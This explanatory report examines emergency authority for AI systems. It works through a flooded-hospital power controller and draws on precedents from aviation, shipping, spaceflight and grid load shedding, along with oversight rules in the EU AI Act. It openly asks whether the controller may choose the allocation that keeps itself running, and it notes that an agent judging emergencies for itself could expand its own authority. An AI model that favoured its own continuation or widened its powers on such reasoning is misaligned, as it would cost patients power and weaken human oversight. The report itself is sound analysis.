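# AI systems with authority over resources and human safety in emergencies: what they may decide, whether they may protect themselves, and who answers

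## What does it mean to put an AI in charge in an emergency?

Software helps distribute electricity, steer vehicles, run medical equipment and relay calls for rescue. On an ordinary day, a mistake in any of these mostly wastes time or money, and someone can correct it. In an emergency, the same systems may determine who gets power, transport or help in time, and a wrong setting can kill people.

Some of this software is now artificial intelligence (AI). Its most important feature here, described in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), is that machine learning lets a system reach a goal without explicit instructions for getting there, so the people who build and use it are less certain what it will do. The paper, by a York group of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, writes a machine's "decisions" and "actions" with an asterisk to distinguish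 them from a person's. The asterisk is clumsy, but the caution is sound. Saying that a machine decides or chooses means only that its output determines what happens.

Crisis conditions exist when lives are at risk, time is short, and resources or communications are inadequate for normal procedure, all at the same time. A hospital that loses mains power but has a week's fuel for its generators has a serious fault, but its managers can still go through the usual approvals. If the hospital had neither fuel nor working telephones, they could not follow that process.

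Emergency authority is the right to act in a crisis without asking for approval first. A system may lack this right even when it is able to act. For example, a control system may be wired to cut power to every room in a building but not be allowed to cut it to any of them.

### The flooded hospital

A flood has cut a hypothetical hospital off from the grid. Relief is ten hours away, and the hospital has only 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of stored energy. Intensive care needs 60 kilowatts (kW) and the other wards need 50 kW. An AI controller shares out the power by switching circuits on and off, and it needs 10 kW itself, including cooling and communications. Running everything until relief arrives would take (60 + 50 + 10) × 10 = 1,200 kWh, so the hospital is 200 kWh short.

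The example assumes that intensive care gets power first. That is already triage, which means deciding who gets help first, or at all, when there is not enough for everyone. Ten hours of intensive care use 600 kWh, leaving 400 kWh for everything else. What happens next depends on the controller.

| | Controller stays on | Controller switches itself off at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, ten hours | 600 kWh | 600 kWh |
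| Controller, ten hours | 100 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Left for the other wards | 300 kWh | 400 kWh |
| Ward power at 50 kW | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Wards without power before relief | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The controller's own consumption therefore leaves the wards with two hours less power. But if it is switched off, staff must switch circuits by hand in a flooded building, which takes time and attention away from patients, and they may make mistakes. The table doesn't include these effects, and without them nobody can tell which column is better for the patients.

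May the controller choose between the two columns, or must a person choose? If the controller may choose, may it choose the column that keeps it running? If someone on a ward dies in the seventh hour, with the power gone and the controller still on, who answers for the death?

In this report, self-protection means any behaviour by which a system keeps itself intact or running, whatever the cause. The term does not imply feeling or intent. It covers an engineer's line of code that reserves 10 kW for the controller before anything else, and it would also cover a plan to do the same that the controller had worked out unprompted. Self-protection is instrumental when its only justification is that people need the system to protect them.

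### Three degrees of authority

Putting an AI "in charge" can mean three different arrangements. In the first, the system only advises. A hospital's power controller, for example, displays a schedule, and an engineer throws every switch. In the second, the system acts unless a person stops it. The controller announces that the wards will lose power in two minutes, and cuts the power unless somebody presses a button. In the third, the system acts alone, and the staff learn that the power is being cut only when it goes off. The system has emergency authority only in the second and third arrangements, because in the first the engineer keeps it.

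Engineers have long graded automation in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents (software that takes actions as well as producing text) by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. The well-known levels of driving automation descend from that scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents and names each after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an operator, the agent does nothing until the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. When the user is an observer, they can only watch the agent and switch it off.

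Emergency authority seems at odds with these five levels. At the approver level, an agent handles routine matters by itself and asks for approval when the risk is high. Feng and colleagues likewise recommend the operator level for work where the stakes are high and an inaccurate action would have serious consequences. A system with emergency authority instead asks permission on ordinary days and acts without it in an emergency, because time is short, a factor that a scale based only on stakes does not capture.

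The degrees also become harder to tell apart under pressure. An engineer who approves each suggestion within a second or two while forty alarms sound is formally taking advice, but the controller's output settles the matter almost as surely as if it had acted alone. Similarly, a stop button keeps a system at the second degree only while somebody can see the warning and reach the button in time, and communications often fail in a crisis. If the warning goes to a dead telephone, the controller is acting alone, even if the manual says a person can stop it.

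A system's capability does not determine how much authority it has. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy, the extent to which a system can operate without its user's involvement, as the designer's decision. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator runs all day without supervision, so it is highly autonomous even though it can do very little. The hospital could use both distinctions by letting the controller act alone on corridor lighting but only advise on the wards, and by not connecting it to the intensive care circuits at all.

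### Moral agents, moral patients and legal persons

Whether the controller itself could be among those who answer for a death, or have its own claim to stay switched on, depends on whether it is a moral agent, a moral patient or a legal person. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and deserve blame for what it does. A moral patient has interests that count morally for their own sake. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A healthy adult is all three, so people seldom need to distinguish the terms.

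An infant is a legal person and a moral patient, meaning that its interests matter morally, but it is not a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes full moral status for infants as common ground, although philosophers have found it very hard to construct a theory that grants it to infants and withholds it from most animals. A newborn also has legal rights but cannot enter into a contract. It lacks what Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions.

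With a company the pattern is nearly the reverse. It owns property, signs contracts, and sues and gets sued in its own name, but it has no welfare that anyone could hurt. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a proposal about legal status for AI, uses the company as its standard example of legal agency without moral status. Whether a company is a moral agent is disputed. As Fourie recounts, the philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a firm's organisational chart and decision rules turn the acts of many individuals into decisions of the firm itself. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always begin with the members, and that the firm only carries out what they intend. Porter and colleagues count institutions as moral agents, but in a weak sense that ultimately reduces to the people inside them.

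Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives simple animals as the clear example of patients that are not agents, since they can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. In law, animals are usually property. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, sought habeas corpus, a court's review of whether a detention is lawful, for five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh zoo. In October 2026 the Superior Court of Pennsylvania upheld the dismissal. Judge Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, adopted the trial judge's reasoning that "person" in the state's statutes includes a corporation, a partnership or a trust, but does not include an elephant for habeas corpus, and that any change is for the legislature. Hawaii's Supreme Court heard a similar plea for two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo on 9 November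 2026 and had not yet ruled when Angarone (2026) reported on the hearing in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*.

Legal personality does not require a living thing or a group of people. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador among the entities that have it. A state could also grant it to an AI system, though according to Porter and colleagues no legal system has done so. Granting it would not settle whether the AI was also a moral agent or a moral patient.

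The word "autonomous" can be similarly confusing. Müller distinguishes the engineer's sense, the degree to which a system runs without human control, from the philosopher's sense, in which autonomy is the basis of responsibility. The hospital's controller could run for ten hours with nobody watching and be highly autonomous in the engineer's sense, but it would not follow that anyone could sensibly blame it.

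### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a short story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, labels each use and points out that the captain's excuse makes sense. A storm can be responsible for a wreck in the sense of causing it, but not in any of the other senses.

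Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's scheme to AI, and their version fits the hospital case well. Suppose the controller stayed on, the wards lost power after six hours, and a patient whose breathing equipment was plugged into a ward socket died in the seventh hour.

The plainest sense is having caused the death, which does not in itself imply criticism. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The flood meets that test, and so does the controller's power consumption, because with the controller off and staff managing the switches, the wards would have had power until the end of the eighth hour. If the patient had died in the ninth hour, switching the controller off at the start would not have kept the socket live.

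Someone may also be responsible in the sense of having a duty. Such a duty comes with a role and usually concerns the future. For example, the duty engineer is responsible for the power supply tonight, whether or not anything goes wrong. The controller also has a role, but Porter and colleagues would say that it has only tasks, because they assign moral and legal duties to people and institutions.

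A person deserves blame for a death only if they helped cause it, had a real choice, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of the care that people owe one another. An engineer who ignored a warning may meet all four conditions, while one who never received it may meet only the first, or none. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and nobody seems to have had the knowledge or control that blame requires.

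Finally, someone may owe compensation, which is a question for the law of civil liability. Claimants in common-law countries usually sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. But an employer can also have to pay for an employee's wrong, and under strict liability a manufacturer can have to pay for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. So someone can owe compensation without being to blame. People may also blame something that can't pay, such as an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which people read about AI failures that involved a moral violation. They attributed more wrongness to the AI system, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The study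 also cites research in which respondents held developers and users alike responsible for harm by machines, but expected the developers to pay more.

"Who is responsible?" may therefore have several correct answers in the case of the patient who died in the seventh hour. The controller's power consumption was a cause of the death, and the duty engineer was in charge of the supply. A manager who had turned down a larger battery the year before might be to blame, if anyone is, and the hospital might have to pay compensation.

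## What emergency authority do people and machines already have?

The law let some people act in an emergency without permission long before machines could. It gave the broadest powers to ship masters and aircraft pilots, who often cannot reach anyone who could approve a decision.

### Masters and pilots

Ship Inspection, a website about maritime rules, quotes a regulation on the authority of a ship's master, the person in command, from the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Nobody, including the owner, the charterer and the operating company, may prevent or restrict a decision that is necessary in the master's "professional judgement" to keep people safe at sea and protect the marine environment. The regulation limits interference by others rather than listing the acts a master may take. For example, if the master judges it necessary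 to turn back from a storm, a charterer with a delivery date may not forbid it.

*The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997) put an earlier version of this rule into British law. They left intact the powers of harbour masters and of the pilots who guide ships into port, so the ship master's discretion had limits near land.

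American law gives an aircraft's pilot in command similar powers. Under *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), the pilot is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in the same part of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can then demand a written report. The *AIM* (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic controller's clearance must notify the controller as soon as possible and obtain an amended one.

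The pilot therefore acts first and must personally explain any broken rule afterward. A ship's master can also face criminal prosecution. An Italian court sentenced Francesco Schettino, master of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, to 16 years in prison after the ship's wreck in 2012 killed 32 people.

Both rules let masters and pilots judge for themselves whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Neither rule defines an emergency by a measurement. It probably helps that masters and pilots are trained and licensed, that they usually share the danger, and that a bad decision can end their career or put them in prison. The machines described below have much less discretion, and a physical measurement usually determines when they act.

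### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

Airliners carry a device, usually the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. Germany's air accident investigators (BFU) describe how it works in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of other aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, bearing and altitude. It recalculates the time until their closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to the other aircraft when 48 seconds remain, and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, when 35 seconds remain. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

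TCAS doesn't take into account the controller's instructions or the pilots' intentions. According to *Use of TCAS*, an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, TCAS isn't connected to the autopilot except on some Airbus aircraft. On most airliners, a pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre by hand.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. One of the two night-shift controllers in Zurich responsible for that airspace had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was working at two desks with two radio frequencies and was busy with a delayed Airbus. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode without the visual conflict warning and had switched off the direct telephone lines to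 neighbouring control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe got a conflict alarm about two minutes before the collision. Staff there tried to telephone Zurich eleven times but never got through.

The recorders on both aircraft allowed the BFU to reconstruct the last 50 seconds.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
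| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb". Pilot begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend". Pilot begins to descend | |
| 29 | Acknowledges the controller | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | | Reports its descent by radio | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". Still descending | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

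In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight said that TCAS had issued a climb advisory. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot spoke up again after the second advisory, but nobody acted on it. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

TCAS had worked as designed. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. But engineers had already developed a modification to TCAS that, in Eurocontrol's analysis, would have reversed the advisories during the encounter and separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing's crew followed the new instruction.

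The Tupolev's crew had conflicting guidance when they acted against TCAS. Their operations manual described the system in a way that gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The BFU found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident. It also assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

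The accident is a strong argument against leaving the choice to pilots once TCAS has issued an advisory. An instruction to climb is safe only because the other aircraft is getting the opposite instruction. If one crew follows a controller instead, it becomes dangerous for the other crew to follow TCAS. The controller could not easily have known that the instructions conflicted, because TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground.

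In October 2002, the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, recommended that pilots should have to follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, whatever the controller says. That is now the rule in Europe. The UK version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond to an advisory immediately and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, unless compliance would endanger the aircraft. After a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller is also not responsible for separating the affected aircraft until the crew has returned, or is returning, to its clearance.

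UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, however, keeps the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision, including manoeuvres based on TCAS. On most aircraft TCAS can only advise, since it cannot move the controls, but the law gives its advice priority over a human controller's order. The pilot must follow that advice and remains responsible for the flight. A simple scale of autonomy would not capture this arrangement.

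### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

TCAS is of little use to an unconscious pilot, and fighter pilots can pass out in hard turns because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. The US Air Force therefore fitted many of its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take over the controls.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's magazine, describes an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity (5 g), and then returns control to the pilot. In one case, a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from over three miles up to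 below 4,400 feet before the system recovered it. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, could not tell at first whether the student or the system had recovered the jet.

The design has three requirements in a fixed order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not endanger the aircraft or pilot or exceed their limits. Second, it must not interfere with legitimate flying, including low-level missions and close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. This requirement comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a needless climb could spoil an attack or cause an accident. The designers therefore accept that the system will fail to prevent some crashes in order to avoid wrong interventions. A pilot can also cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

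The evidence that Auto GCAS works is good by the standards of emergency automation. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies an F-16 into the ground, a type that accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths. That estimate comes from an organisation that helped develop the system, but the saves are real incidents. They are also morally easy cases, because the same manoeuvre saves both the pilot and the aircraft.

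### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland goes further and can take over the rest of a flight. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, describes it as the first certified system able to fly and land an aircraft in an emergency without human intervention. Once active, it chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio calls and lands.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways the system can start. Someone on board can press a button. The system can also take over if it detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and then gets no response from the pilot. Or it can take over after an emergency descent mode has brought the aircraft to a lower altitude, if the pilot doesn't respond.

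*Hands Off*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes how an aircraft takes control in steps when a pilot flies erratically. It first nudges the controls to keep speed and bank angle within limits. If the pilot keeps resisting, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot then leaves the autopilot on for a while, Autoland begins the landing sequence. The pilot can still cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot button or the red disconnect button on the yoke. The display then shows how to restart it, in case a passenger pressed the button by mistake.

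Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there.

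Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but neither pilot was incapacitated. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* carries a statement from Chris Townsley, the head of the operating company, who said that the crew had deliberately left the system on. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, the pressure loss was unexplained, and they could not switch off some of the system's functions while keeping others. Townsley cited the pilots' emergency authority under the American rule and said that they had been ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes a shorter FAA statement, which says that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and that the system was activated.

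Autoland landed the aircraft safely while broadcasting a false account of the emergency. The false message did no reported harm, but controllers and rescuers use such messages to plan, and a machine's mistaken diagnosis could send help to the wrong place in a wider disaster. The pilots exercised their own authority when they chose to leave the system on, which they judged to be the safest option available.

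One landing is little evidence of Autoland's reliability. Daleo reported in October 2026 that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system and that this landing was still its only recorded use in a real emergency. Most of the evidence on its performance comes from tests and demonstrations.

### Automatic load shedding

Autoland and Auto GCAS are designed to save everyone on board. Automatic load shedding cuts off some electricity customers so that the grid can keep supplying the rest, which makes it the existing system most similar to the hospital controller.

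An electricity grid must balance generation and consumption from moment to moment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole system. To prevent this, grid companies install relays that measure the frequency and disconnect local circuits when it drops to a set level. In continental Europe, the European Union's 2017 network code on electricity emergency and restoration requires disconnection to begin at 49 hertz with at least 5% of the load, and to proceed in at least six steps until about 45% of the load is off at 48 hertz.

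In Great Britain on 9 August 2019, a wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost together after a lightning strike, and the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, and the distribution companies reconnected them all within about 45 minutes. Load shedding did not prevent the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

A relay disconnects a whole circuit, which may supply houses, a factory and somebody's home breathing machine, and it can't distinguish between them. People in the grid companies decide beforehand which circuits to disconnect at each step and which important sites to protect. Their choices can be poor. In 2019, for example, Newcastle Airport was among the customers cut off.

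Nobody can override the relay as it cuts the power, because it acts in a fraction of a second. Engineers choose its settings beforehand, and operators decide afterward when it is safe to reconnect. The grid companies made those choices and have to explain them to the regulator. The relay has authority to act alone, but only over one switch and in response to one measurement. Shipping has a distant parallel in general average, an old rule under which a master, who can look at the cargo first as the relay cannot, may sacrifice some of it to save the ship, and all the owners share the loss.

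### Ships, spacecraft and the EU AI Act

Rule-makers are now writing requirements for systems that handle a wider range of tasks. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no* (2026) reports that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory while member states try it out. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

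Under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, a human master retains overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) adds that the crew managing such a ship, on board or remotely, should be able to understand the system's output, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it.

This is hard to reconcile with the code's definition of an autonomous ship. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, worked from an advanced draft because the final text was not public. The draft defined autonomous ships by their ability to operate without human assistance or interaction, but also required human oversight and control. It acknowledged this contradiction but did not resolve it, and Friedman doubts that a completely autonomous function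 could exist in practice under such rules.

The objection is serious, but the two requirements are compatible if a ship usually runs by itself and a person steps in when needed. The harder case is a storm that cuts the link to shore. The master ashore is still responsible for the ship but, unlike a master on the bridge, can neither see its situation nor change its course.

NASA has a more precise rule for spacecraft that carry people. Its human-rating requirements, NPR 8705.2C, state that the crew must be able to manually override high-level software and automation, including an automatic decision to abort, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Because a crew could be too slow to react, the same document also requires the spacecraft to start an abort automatically during ascent if it detects that the launch vehicle is about to fail catastrophically. The crew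 may still overrule that abort if there is time to do so safely.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more settings. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists among the high-risk uses AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's life and health. Annex III of the Act covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes the dispatch of police, firefighters or medical help, or triages patients in emergency healthcare.

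The hospital's controller does not clearly fit any of these classes. It ranks circuits rather than patients, so it may not count as a triage system, even though its ranking affects which patients stay safe. The high-risk category most likely to cover it is safety components in the supply of electricity, but lawyers could dispute whether that phrase includes a hospital's internal wiring.

If the system does fall under them, Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard or reverse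 what the system produces, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires a person to approve every action beforehand. The controller could lawfully cut power to a corridor and leave an engineer to reverse the decision. But oversight could hardly be called effective if the engineer's only link to the controller had failed in the flood. Using the stop button is safe only if the circuits stay in a condition that keeps patients alive after the controller halts. The hospital would have to agree on that condition with its engineers and clinicians before the flood.

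These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, including emergency calls, dispatch and triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. Until then, operators of these systems must rely on other law, including product safety and medical device rules, and on their own judgement.

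### What a general-purpose agent would lack

The machines already in service have narrow tasks. TCAS separates aircraft vertically, Auto GCAS avoids the ground, and a load-shedding relay opens a circuit. Autoland does the most, but only what is needed to get one aircraft onto a runway. Because these tasks are narrow, engineers can test a large share of the situations each system will meet. General-purpose AI agents do not have narrow tasks. A hospital might use the same agent to answer messages, order supplies and reroute power, and 1,670 tests could not cover the combinations.

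People also set these machines' priorities in advance, when they were not under time pressure. A developer can give an AI agent a ranked list of priorities, but an instruction such as "intensive care comes first" gives less assurance than a relay setting because the agent has to interpret it. The agent might count a recovery room as intensive care, or decide that protecting the whole building's power supply serves intensive care better. Sometimes it would be right, and its flexibility could save people whom a fixed list would not. But nobody could know beforehand how it would depart from the list.

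Emergency authority also depends on who or what decides that an emergency has begun. A pilot makes that judgement, whereas the relay acts when the frequency reaches 49 hertz. An agent that judges for itself whether there is a crisis can expand its own authority, even by honest mistake. Much simpler systems can make such mistakes, as Autoland did when it falsely reported that pilots were incapacitated. One solution is to let the agent assess the situation but have a separate measurement, or a person, switch on its emergency powers.

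An override is easier to supply, because a hospital can give almost any system a physical switch that disconnects it from the circuits it controls. The switch is much more useful when the person holding it can tell that something is wrong. An F-16 pilot can feel an unwanted climb, and the King Air's crew could watch their altitude and route, but an engineer watching an agent make hundreds of small adjustments may see nothing unusual until a ward loses power. Load shedding also shows that people can't always override an action while it is happening. When they can't, the other limits have to be much tighter.

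The law can require a named person to answer for the outcome, whatever the technology. It has done so for pilots who follow TCAS, and the IMO's code does so for ships' masters ashore. But naming a person does not give that person control. The more an agent's behaviour surprises the people responsible for it, the less their responsibility resembles that of a pilot who chose to leave Autoland on.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose letting AI decide alone in low-risk work, requiring human supervision at moderate risk, and limiting AI to a supporting role in high-risk operations, where people make the final decision. This is a reasonable default for surgery or weapons, where there may be a competent person with time to decide. It is too strict as a rule for every emergency, because sometimes nobody can decide in time. Under a blanket rule against machines acting alone, the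 F-16 student would have died. Auto GCAS and the relay do not learn from data as modern AI does, so Liu and Xu's rule does not directly prohibit them. Still, they show that high stakes alone do not determine whether a machine should act, and that a machine following a fixed rule is sometimes enough.

The flooded hospital could use such a rule. Its controller would cut power to the wards when the battery holds just enough energy to run a list of protected circuits until relief arrives. With everything on, the building draws 120 kW from its 1,000 kWh battery. If the list contains intensive care and the controller, which together need 70 kW, the wards lose power after six hours, with 280 kWh left. If the list contains only intensive care, the wards and the controller both lose power after six hours and forty minutes, with 200 kWh left. The wards gain forty minutes of power, but the staff must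 manage the remaining circuits by hand for the last three hours and twenty minutes before relief arrives. Engineers can test this rule in an afternoon, but someone at the hospital must decide whether the controller belongs on the list.

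## Which life-and-death decisions may be left to an AI?

The rule that cuts power to the flooded hospital's wards is easy to test, but a test shows only that the circuits open at the right battery level. Whether the hospital may leave that decision to a machine depends on how the power cut affects people. Freeing someone from a lift and flooding a corridor with people in it can both be life-and-death decisions, but they need very different justifications.

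### Five kinds of decision

The table gives five kinds of decision that the controller could face, in rough order of how hard they are to justify.

| Kind | Example in the hospital | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free rescue | A lift stops between floors with a nurse inside while water enters the shaft. The controller raises it. | Almost nobody |
| Division | A boat brings a spare battery. Two dark wards ask for it, and it can supply only one. | The ward that goes without |
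| Withdrawal | After six hours, the controller cuts power to wards where patients are using it to breathe. | Patients who had a working supply |
| Sacrifice | Water is about to reach the main battery. The controller diverts it into a corridor where two porters are sheltering. | People who were safe until then |
| Override | A patient has refused a breathing machine, and the controller starts it anyway. | The person whose decision it overrules |

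Even raising the lift takes some power from the wards. If it uses 0.1 kWh, they lose about seven seconds of supply. Nobody would leave the nurse in the shaft to save that much, but five hundred equally small tasks would use about an hour of the wards' supply.

Dividing scarce resources among patients and withdrawing them from someone already using them can both leave one patient alive and another dead, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters. In British and American medical ethics, stopping a treatment is generally considered no worse than not starting it. But that principle developed for patients whom the treatment no longer helps. Taking a working machine from one patient to help another is harder to defend, because the machine is keeping the first patient alive and that patient may have given up other options, such as an earlier transfer to a hospital that wasn't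 flooded.

The six-hour rule is a withdrawal because the ward patients are already using the supply when the circuit opens, although an engineer might think of it as dividing up kilowatt-hours. Staff could bring it closer to a division by telling the wards in the first hour when the power will stop, which would leave time to move the patients who need it most.

Sacrifice exposes people to a danger that was not heading for them. Philosophers study it through the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may switch the trolley to a side track where it will kill one person, but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. Diverting the water resembles switching the track, so not every moral theory condemns it.

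Overriding a human decision comes last because someone entitled to decide has already done so. A competent adult may refuse treatment that would save their life, and most legal systems require doctors to respect the refusal. A duty engineer has less authority over other people's lives than patients have over their own. If the engineer tells the controller to keep a ward running past the sixth hour, the order uses up power that intensive care patients will need, and those patients had no say in it.

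### The case for delegation

Speed is the best argument for letting an AI decide. In an invented example, a fault cuts power to the breathing machines of ten ward patients, and the machines have no batteries. Each minute without power adds two percentage points to each patient's risk of dying, and an engineer needs five minutes to reach the panel, so waiting leads to 10 × 0.02 × 5 = 1 expected death. An AI controller acts at once, but one time in twenty it closes the wrong breaker and two patients die, which comes to 0.1 expected deaths. With these numbers, waiting would be better only if the controller closed the wrong breaker more than half the time.

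The same arithmetic gives a different result for the six-hour cut-off. The staff know from the first hour that the power will run out, so a doctor and an engineer have most of the night to decide who should lose it. Waiting for their decision does no harm until the battery reaches its threshold, while the controller's errors could still do harm. The need for speed is a reason to delegate sudden decisions, but this one, the gravest in the flood, isn't sudden. It could become urgent if the telephones fail or the only doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest.

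A second advantage is consistency. In *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), a press release on a triage case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reports that, according to experts, professionals often misjudge the lives of people with disabilities, and unconscious stereotypes can affect treatment. A machine can apply the same criterion to every patient at any hour, but it will do so even if the criterion is flawed.

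During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American hospitals planned to rank patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. This score gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems, and a higher total means a worse outlook. In 2021 Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues compared its predictions with actual deaths among 113,158 patients at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In simulated triage, the score wrongly placed 9.4% of all Black patients below the highest priority. Leaving out creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, reduced the error.

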